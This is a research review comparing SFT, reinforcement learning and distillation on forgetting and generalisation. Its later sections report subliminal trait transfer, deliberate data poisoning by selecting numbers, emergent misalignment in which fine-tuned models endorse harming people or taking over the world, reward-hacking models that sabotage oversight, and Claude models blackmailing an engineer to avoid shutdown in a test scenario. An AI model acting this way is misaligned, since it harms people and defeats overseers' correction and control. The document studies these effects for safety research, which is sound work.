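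Adam Kalai and colleagues later put more of the blame on grading. They argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", which makes guessing the better policy. The same incentive exists when a model trains on its own attempts with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess that is right 10% of the time then gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. If the reward for a wrong answer is −1 instead, guessing has the higher average reward only when the model is right more than half the time.

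## Forgetting and generalisation after training on outside data

Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can make it misstate facts it used to state correctly. This is one form of forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities after training on a new task. In 2025 several groups reported that SFT causes much more forgetting than reinforcement learning and generalises worse to unfamiliar versions of a task. Many researchers concluded that training on a model's own outputs protects its abilities. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the learning rate often affects forgetting much more than the source of the training text does, although training on a model's own outputs seems to help with harder tasks.

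### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some copies with GRPO, using a reward for success and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained others with SFT on the same prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths demonstrations and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only correct answers. They measured forgetting with six tests unrelated to the training tasks, covering general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

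A single SFT run might cause a lot of forgetting just because its learning rate was badly chosen. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task accuracy and forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in maths.

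One study investigated what determines forgetting, using a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network learned to classify pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Forgetting was the resulting loss of accuracy on clothing. For the digits, an answer counted as correct if it and the digit pictured were both even or both odd, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4.

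The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original network to the fine-tuned one, measured on the digit task. A curve fitted to this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and SFT and reinforcement learning runs lay on the same curve. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%. Developers can compute it from the new task's prompts alone, which is useful because nobody can list every ability a model might lose.

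### Two tests with off-policy data

Shenfeld and colleagues also chose the SFT labels to control the distance directly, because a good predictor isn't necessarily a cause. Suppose the original network, when shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%, so it is right 80% of the time. The closest distribution that is always right gives each even digit 20%, and its KL to the original is ln(0.20/0.16) = 0.22. Answering 0 every time is also right, but its KL is ln(1/0.16) = 1.83.

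One of the ordinary SFT runs labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and the network forgot a lot. When the labels were drawn from the closest correct distribution instead, SFT gave a better trade-off than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off.

Both tests used off-policy data, with labels from a formula in the first and from another model in the second. They are strong evidence that a model can keep its abilities without training on its own fresh samples. On this account, the training target needs to be close to what the model already does.

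Reinforcement learning tends to have a target close to the starting model. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, a policy gradient step moves the model towards the distribution of its own correct answers, which is the always-correct distribution closest to the model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, under assumptions about the available policies that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof uses the KL averaged over the new model's outputs, while their best predictor of forgetting uses the KL averaged over the original model's. The difference hardly mattered in the digit task, where the KL used in the proof also predicted forgetting well, with an R² of 0.93.

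The researchers also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler on-policy method that ignores wrong answers caused little forgetting. SFT and SimPO, a preference method that uses stored wrong answers, caused more. The researchers concluded that the protection against forgetting comes from on-policy data rather than from learning from wrong answers. But the on-policy methods trained on Qwen's own text, while the correct answers used in SFT and SimPO came from GPT-4o. The comparison therefore can't show whether the on-policy methods caused less forgetting because their text was freshly generated during training or because it was text Qwen was already likely to produce.

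### The model's own answers, stored and fresh

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) do separate the two in *Retaining by Doing*, which first appeared in October 2025. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT answers. The table gives the change in percentage points on the new task, followed by the average change on other tasks.

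| New task | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

They then ran SFT on correct answers that each model had written before training. The text was familiar to the models, but that was not enough to prevent forgetting. The 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after training on the larger model's. When they collected new answers at the start of every pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and still reached about the same accuracy on the new task. GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

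Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL predicts forgetting. Across 18 combinations of model, method and task, the correlation was 0.52, equivalent to an R² of 0.27, far below the 0.71 in the earlier study. Much of the difference seems to come from combining tasks. SFT runs had KLs of about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown and 3 to 48 on MMLU, yet the models forgot similar amounts. Within a single task, correlations calculated from the published figures are about 0.90 for MMLU and Countdown and 0.75 for IFEval, on six runs each. KL therefore looks useful for comparing runs on one task but not for comparing tasks. It can also rank similar runs wrongly. In the MMLU example above, the small Llama had a higher KL when it trained on the larger model's answers (48.4 against 39.3) but forgot less.

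A simulation meant to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less uses one bell curve to represent old knowledge and another to represent the new task. A model with a single bell curve had to stretch or move it, and lost slightly less of the old curve with forward KL than with reverse KL. When the model started with two curves, reverse KL moved one towards the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while forward KL also took probability from the old curve. However, the forward KL run that learned the task used a learning rate of 0.15, while reverse KL used 0.01. Forward KL failed to learn the task at 0.01, so the simulation doesn't show how the direction of the KL affects forgetting at equal learning rates. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was far from both starting curves.

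### Lower learning rates and smaller batches

Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate for SFT on a model's own answers. It reduced forgetting, but the model never caught up on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) lowered the learning rate and also used smaller batches, which allow more updates in each pass, and got a different result. They reran four of the comparisons, listed again with the change on the new task first and the change on the other tasks second.

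| Model and new task | SFT, high rate and large batches | SFT, lower rate and smaller batches | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.34 / −33.00 | +12.13 / +0.55 | +11.95 / −1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.56 / −25.92 | +18.16 / −1.60 | +21.39 / −1.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.32 / −24.00 | +6.23 / −2.72 | +8.65 / −0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.25 / −20.77 | +24.61 / −3.88 | +21.60 / −0.26 |

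The 8-billion-parameter model's change in MMLU score went from a 33-point loss to a small gain, with the same off-policy answers and loss function. In the rerun that reproduced the severe forgetting, SFT's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. GRPO still preserved more of the smaller model's abilities than SFT did, but most of the original gap between them was gone.

Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that needs only demonstrations. The student writes an answer and is trained to match the token probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself that is given the demonstration. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with many settings and chose the best for each method, weighting the new task and earlier abilities equally. SFT and SDFT did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, SFT gained 23.3 points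 and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which helps a developer who can't test many settings. But it took about 1.9 times as much computation to train, and it too caused severe forgetting when the learning rate was too high. The search for good settings can use fewer tests. Three of the nine tests of earlier abilities, chosen using the chemistry task, led to the same settings as all nine on the other two tasks.

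At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model had to write an answer, such as a program, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Part of the apparent forgetting may therefore come from the model failing to write usable answers rather than losing knowledge.

Changing which tokens count in the loss can also reduce forgetting without making the data on-policy. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to "confident conflicts", tokens that get a low probability because the model confidently predicts a different one. These are common in outside text and rare in a model's own. Leaving out tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and uncertainty almost eliminated forgetting in the paper's tests. But a confident conflict can be what the model needs to learn, as when it confidently predicts that Australia's capital is Sydney.

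### Changing one thing at a time

Ordinary comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning simultaneously change the source of the text, the loss, the kind of feedback and often the learning rate. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) used distillation to separate these factors in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. A teacher can supply next-token probabilities after any prefix, so they could change the source of the prefixes and keep everything else the same.

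Their main experiments distilled Llama-3.1-8B teachers into Llama-3.2-1B students on medical questions, chemistry questions and Countdown with three numbers. They first trained a separate teacher for each task so that it had something to teach. Then they trained students with every combination of three choices:

- rollouts from the student or from the teacher;
- forward or reverse KL at each prefix, computed over the whole vocabulary;
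- a learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.00005.

Each combination had three runs of 150 updates, each with a different random seed. The best average accuracy was 72% with student rollouts and 73% with teacher rollouts. The direction of the KL mattered more than the source of the rollouts. Forward KL scored 71% to 73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Average scores on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the low rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the high rate. In a finer sweep on Countdown, the students trained on *teacher* rollouts forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison at equal learning rates. With forward KL, the low rate was also enough to reach top accuracy on the new task, so the high rate caused severe forgetting without improving accuracy.

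The learning rate also determined how many weights changed. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model, which seemed a possible reason why it causes less forgetting. In these runs, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed practically the same at the low learning rate and 52% to 60% at the high one, and it made little difference whether the rollouts came from the student or the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues had already traced the unchanged weights in their own runs to rounding, because a very small update can be lost in a low-precision number format. When they used a more precise format, all the weights changed but performance stayed the same.

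The main patterns held for Qwen2.5 models and when the KL was estimated from single tokens, which takes less compute. They also held without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, although reverse KL then became much less stable.

### Which explanation survives

In the controlled study, students trained on their own rollouts did not forget less than students trained on the teacher's rollouts with the same teacher, loss and learning rate. This weakens the claim that sampling from the current model is in itself what preserves earlier abilities.

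This is compatible with the idea that distance from the original model matters. In these experiments, training on either student or teacher rollouts moved the student towards the same teacher, so there was no obvious reason for one set of students to end up much further from the original model. By contrast, SFT and reinforcement learning usually have different targets. Demonstrations by DeepSeek-R1 pull a small Qwen model towards R1's way of writing, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, including those the model already gives. This difference probably explains why Shenfeld and colleagues still found a gap between the two methods after trying many learning rates, and why the gap was largest in maths.

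It is less clear why the learning rate has such a large effect. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how well the model fitted the new data, but neither measure distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. A next step would be to check whether a higher rate also moves the model's outputs further from those of the original model.

The benefit of fresh answers that Chen and colleagues found is the hardest result to reconcile. Training on fresh samples may make a model less vulnerable to aggressive settings, as SDFT's wider range of safe learning rates also suggests. But Piskorz and colleagues found no such protection, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B at the high learning rate, forgetting generally got worse as the rollouts moved closer to the student's own writing. One difference is that SFT used only correct fresh answers, while the distilled student had to match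 a teacher on everything the student wrote, including mistakes. Nobody has yet tested whether this explains the disagreement.

The blogger nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, defends the on-policy explanation with a small experiment on fixing bugs without rewriting the surrounding code. The experiment used two teachers. One was trained with SFT, which made it worse at general programming, and scored 28.6% on LiveCodeBench. The other was trained with reinforcement learning and scored 32.0%. Students trained on-policy from these teachers scored 29.7% and 31.4%, respectively. Both students learned the new task equally well, and the first forgot less than its teacher, which nrehiew attributes to training on its own rollouts. But each student's general programming score was closer to its own teacher's than to the other's, so the choice of teacher still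 seems to have mattered. The experiment also didn't include students trained on the teachers' rollouts with the same loss, the comparison that would test the explanation.

Piskorz and colleagues studied students of at most 1.5 billion parameters and responses of at most about 2,000 tokens. They didn't compare SFT with reinforcement learning directly, so rewards could have protective effects that their experiments don't measure.

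### Why forward KL tolerates the teacher's text

The two KL directions respond very differently to a token that the teacher likes and the student hardly ever writes. At a given prefix, let $\pi_S(v)$ and $\pi_T(v)$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$, and let $z_v$ be the student's score for it. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{forward}}}{\partial z_v}=\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)$$

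$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial z_v}=\pi_S(v)\left[\ln\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-D_{\text{reverse}}\right]$$

The first gradient has the same form as the SFT gradient, with the teacher's probabilities in place of a single demonstrated token. Its magnitude never exceeds 1, and it is zero for every token only when the student and teacher agree. The second gradient has the student's probability as a factor, so it almost vanishes for a token that the student rarely writes.

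Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives "factor" a probability of 90% while the student gives it 0.1%. Forward KL pushes the student's score for "factor" up with a gradient of size 0.899. Under reverse KL, the size is 0.001 × (6.80 + 2.29) = 0.009, about a hundredth as much. The teacher's rollouts are full of such tokens because they are sampled from the teacher. Reverse KL therefore does little to teach the student to produce them, and if it doesn't produce them, it may never reach the later prefixes it was trained on.

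Reverse KL can also make updates too large. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it one in a billion, the forward gradient is 0.5 and the reverse gradient is 5.2. The reverse gradient keeps growing as the teacher's probability approaches zero. Piskorz and colleagues prove that a small change in where the prefixes come from has a limited effect on the forward-KL update, as long as the student's scores don't change too sharply with its weights. Reverse KL has no such limit in general.

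On the medical questions at the low learning rate, forward KL scored 67.0% with student rollouts and 68.2% with teacher rollouts, while reverse KL scored 69.3% with student rollouts and 5.7% with teacher rollouts. On-policy data would have looked essential in an experiment that used only reverse KL. The researchers also sampled text from mixtures of the two models. At each end of the range, the text was even more typical of the teacher or student than that model's own output. On Countdown, forward KL stayed above 80% across the whole range, while reverse KL at the low learning rate did well only towards the student's end.

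This may explain why Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that teacher-written prefixes worked worse than saved student-written ones. Their loss used the log-ratio of the student's and teacher's probabilities, which made it closer to reverse KL. Forward KL is probably the better choice for a developer who has to use a teacher's text, and SFT on that text already estimates it.

Another problem with forward KL is that, when the student writes the text, the KL can be small even if the text is nonsense. On the chemistry questions, the student's rollouts became almost random early in training, and so did the teacher's predictions after such text. The KL was then small because both models were equally uncertain. The rollouts recovered from the beginning of each response onwards, since better early tokens gave the teacher sensible text to continue.

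### Memorising the rules or learning the task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) popularised the claim that on-policy training generalises better. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which it had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. They also trained the model to navigate city streets using compass directions, then tested it with directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rules. The table shows accuracy under the new rules.

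| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already been through SFT, because the model needed SFT to answer in a usable format. The table therefore compares switching to reinforcement learning with continuing SFT, rather than each method on its own. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is also partly forgetting, because the model could follow the new rules before the extra SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes a similar distinction between keeping old abilities and learning to generalise. It adds that SFT in such comparisons often used data without long worked reasoning or ran for only a few passes.

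A score near zero could mean that the model no longer understood the task or that it ignored the new rules. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then changed the prompt so that 1 meant up, 2 meant down and so on. The models failed under the new rules, but when the researchers scored their answers to the new prompt by the old rules, the models did almost as well as in training. They had learned to play but ignored the instructions, which had never varied during training.

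Lin and colleagues varied the instructions by replacing the four action words in each Sokoban example with random words and explaining their meanings in the prompt. SFT models then performed much better under unfamiliar rules. This was not enough for harder problems, such as larger grids or five cards, but adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations helped. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning.

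The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn to generalise from off-policy text, but not that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning altogether.

The amount of data may explain another part of the gap. Reinforcement learning trains a model on many attempts at each problem, while an SFT dataset often has one solution per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that SFT generalised much better when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced. When they matched the total number of attempts instead, SFT generalised as well as reinforcement learning. It generalised even better when the solutions came from a careful mixture of sources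 rather than only from a larger model.

### Harder problems after distillation

These replies show that SFT can generalise well, but they don't test whether the student's own text helps when everything else is equal. Piskorz and colleagues tested this by training students on Countdown problems with three numbers and evaluating them on problems with four, which have many more possible combinations. Accuracy rose steadily as the training rollouts went from teacher-like to student-like, which is the clearest advantage of on-policy data in the study. At the low learning rate, rollouts closer to the student's own gave results 10% to 15% higher with both forward and reverse KL. Qwen2.5 students showed the same trend.

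This may be because students make more mistakes on harder problems, and those trained on their own text have had more practice continuing after a mistake. The advantage may also grow with the length of the answer. The teacher's responses in the main experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so the researchers also distilled a maths model whose responses averaged 622. The student started at 53.1% on MATH-500, and the best result, 59.0%, came from student rollouts with reverse KL. This is only suggestive, because they ran each combination once and chose the best checkpoint by its test score.

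The advantage on harder problems didn't reliably last. After 300 more reinforcement learning updates on four-number problems, the best results came from students trained on the *teacher's* rollouts, even though these students had started near 0%. Some students distilled with reverse KL improved quickly and then collapsed. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the model with the best score after SFT isn't necessarily the best starting point for reinforcement learning. A developer planning a later reinforcement learning stage therefore has to compare candidates after that stage, or at least after a short trial of it.

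## Unintended traits and safety behaviour learned from outside data

A developer can test for forgetting because it knows what the model could do before. Unwanted traits are harder to find, since nobody may think to test for them. Offline training seems to offer some protection, because the developer can read a fixed dataset, delete the bad parts and train a trial copy on the rest before changing the real model, whereas fresh rollouts don't exist until training is under way. Inspection works well against problems that are visible in the text, such as insults or wrong answers, but since 2025 researchers have found that models can also pick up traits from text in which no reader could see them.

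### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. A system prompt, meaning a standing instruction, tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
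2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, 30,000 times.
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. A second copy of the same model, without the system prompt, trains on these replies with SFT.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal.

A control student trains on numbers from a teacher that had no system prompt. This is necessary because fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of the teacher's preference.

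The students often acquired the teacher's preference, and preferences for politicians transferred even more strongly than preferences for animals. The Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control version. Reading the teacher's numbers would not have revealed the preference, and a simple classifier trained to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from a control teacher's did barely better than guessing.

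But the effect varied by model and type of data. Ministral 8B acquired almost none of its teachers' preferences. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Training on chess moves also transferred preferences, but more weakly than training on numbers.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same kind of transfer in ordinary prose. A teacher biased toward dolphins paraphrased texts, and checks confirmed that the paraphrases were faithful. After training on them, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference.

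### Why related models share traits

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about models that start from the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$, while the student keeps the original weights. For a given prompt, let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Comparing this step with the teacher's own change gives

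$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the prompt is unrelated to the trait. If the teacher acquired its preference for owls in one small gradient step, then $\Delta$ is the direction that strengthens that preference fastest, so the student's step also strengthens it unless the product is zero. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the product could be negative.

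The theorem covers only very small steps. It also doesn't apply to a teacher that gets its preference from a system prompt, because that teacher has the same weights as the student and $\Delta$ is zero. Many of the experiments use such teachers, so their results need a further explanation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues looked for positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these few "divergence tokens" out of the loss removed most of the transfer.

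Recent papers disagree about whether the teacher and student need a shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they do, because the student needs the same internal structure to map a pattern in the numbers back to the bias that produced it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer still occurred without a shared starting point, but was weaker. They trained thousands of small students on numbers and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

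| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain the third row, where 5,010 students were above every control, because it would rarely put more than 586 there. But the effects between unrelated models are small, and these were base models with 160 million to about a billion parameters. The larger risk is probably within one developer's own models, because a developer that trains several specialists from one model and distils them back into a copy of it meets the theorem's condition exactly.

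Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect too fragile to be a reliable channel. LoRA saves compute in fine-tuning by freezing the model and training a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. In their experiments, the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%.

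Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential. The dependence on context still matters for testing, because a developer who tests the student with a different system prompt from the one in the training data could miss a trait that appears in use.

### What inspection can still catch

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (2026), a preliminary note, Long and Paulo trained models on uniformly random numbers instead of a teacher's outputs. They calculated how far each number would push the model towards answering "elephant" and left some of the numbers out of the loss. This changed the animal the model named as its favourite. The influence came from the selection of numbers, and filtering a dataset is also a form of selection. A developer is unlikely to do this by accident, but someone who supplies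 a dataset could do it on purpose.

Filtering can also fail in commercial training. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone and other models don't: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the examples that show such a trait often worked "surprisingly poorly". Subliminal learning is only one of seven possible reasons the post discusses.

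The training text may not reveal a transferred trait, so researchers have examined the models. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* recommends recording which model wrote each example and testing that model for unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found trait transfer in eight new fine-tuning tasks and describes a method that detected and prevented it without harming task performance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. Testing for one exact trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can strengthen related traits in the student.

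When a student is trained on a teacher's probabilities, inspecting the text misses part of the training signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo had students continue ordinary documents, screened out every mention of a target animal, and trained the students to match the probabilities of a teacher biased toward that animal. The students still acquired the preference. Words related to the animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as before its fine-tuning, even though the text contained none of them. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

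### Harmful behaviour from a misaligned teacher

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that harmful behaviour can pass between models in a similar way to a harmless trait such as a love of wolves. They fine-tuned a teacher to give bad responses on one kind of task, such as medical advice, and then used it to train a copy of the original model on benign requests. For SFT and off-policy distillation, another model filtered out the teacher's bad responses before training.

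The table shows how often the Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but harmful answers in medicine and sport. The rate was 6.7% before training and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Training | On benign requests about many topics | On maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

On-policy training did not protect the student from misalignment here, even though the student wrote all the training text. When Askin and colleagues filtered out harmful student responses before each update, removing about 15% to 20% of all responses, the student became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

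The maths result is somewhat reassuring. Much less harm transferred through the maths examples than through the benign requests, although there were over six times as many maths examples. Some of the transfer through benign requests may have come from slightly bad advice that the filter missed. That can't explain all the transfer, because a misaligned teacher that scored only the reference solutions to the maths problems still raised the student's rate to 21.8%.

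### Broad misbehaviour from insecure code

In *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour also develops others. The behaviour it is trained on is visible in the text, unlike the trait in subliminal learning. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers in favour of harming people or taking over the world.

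Schreiber and Goldstein (2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*) point out that the best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the broad effect did not arise in control conditions where the training data contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. A user who wants a vulnerable program to teach a security class gets what they asked for, but a user who asks for ordinary code is harmed if it contains vulnerabilities they aren't told about. The code can be the same in both cases, so the flaws alone don't cause the misalignment. A filter that examined only the code would therefore treat the two datasets alike.

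In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity associated with toxic characters. Increasing activity along this direction made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on bad examples had apparently strengthened a type of character the model had already learned in pretraining.

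Training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also caused misalignment. Subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones, which makes the harmful examples harder to find by reading the data.

Studies from 2026 disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. But much smaller models seem vulnerable to other data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment in 17% to 35% of responses across four models and three datasets. The results may differ because bad advice is closer than insecure code to the behaviour that the tests measure.

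Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Other groups had reported that a small amount of good data quickly reverses the damage, and Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely with 200 benign examples. When Rao and colleagues controlled for response length, most of this rapid recovery disappeared in their experiments.

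Training settings affect misalignment as well as forgetting. In five of Schreiber and Goldstein's seven misaligned runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any significant misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have avoided it. A sample of a few hundred answers could still miss a low rate of misalignment. With GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

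### Whether outside text is the cause

Reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment without any outside responses. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for its own inaccurate answers to questions. It became broadly misaligned and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so the model must have needed little instruction to adopt this persona.

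The two kinds of training did differ when Wang and colleagues used versions of the models without safety training. With SFT, these versions became about as misaligned as the ordinary ones, but with reinforcement learning they became much more misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in on-policy training. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning can reward bad answers only if the model produces some.

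In a more realistic test, they trained a model on real coding tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on human-written text also had little broad effect, so text isn't dangerous merely because the model didn't write it. The exceptions were cases where the starting model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent.

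Askin and colleagues used one model to write the responses and another, the teacher, to give feedback on them. Both were versions of Qwen3-14B, one misaligned when acting as a medical tutor and the other when summarising sports texts. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the responses. The table gives the student's average rate of harmful answers on four kinds of request.

| Teacher | Responses by the medical tutor | Responses by the sports summariser |
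|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| Sports summariser | 12.8 | 16.4 |

Changing the teacher made a large difference, while changing the author of the text made very little. These two roles can't be separated under SFT, because the text is the only feedback. The experiment suggests that much of the harm blamed on a teacher's text comes from training the student to agree with a bad teacher, which on-policy distillation also does.

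### Teaching good conduct by example

If a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave worse in general, good examples might make it behave better in general. Anthropic tested this after finding that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

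| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

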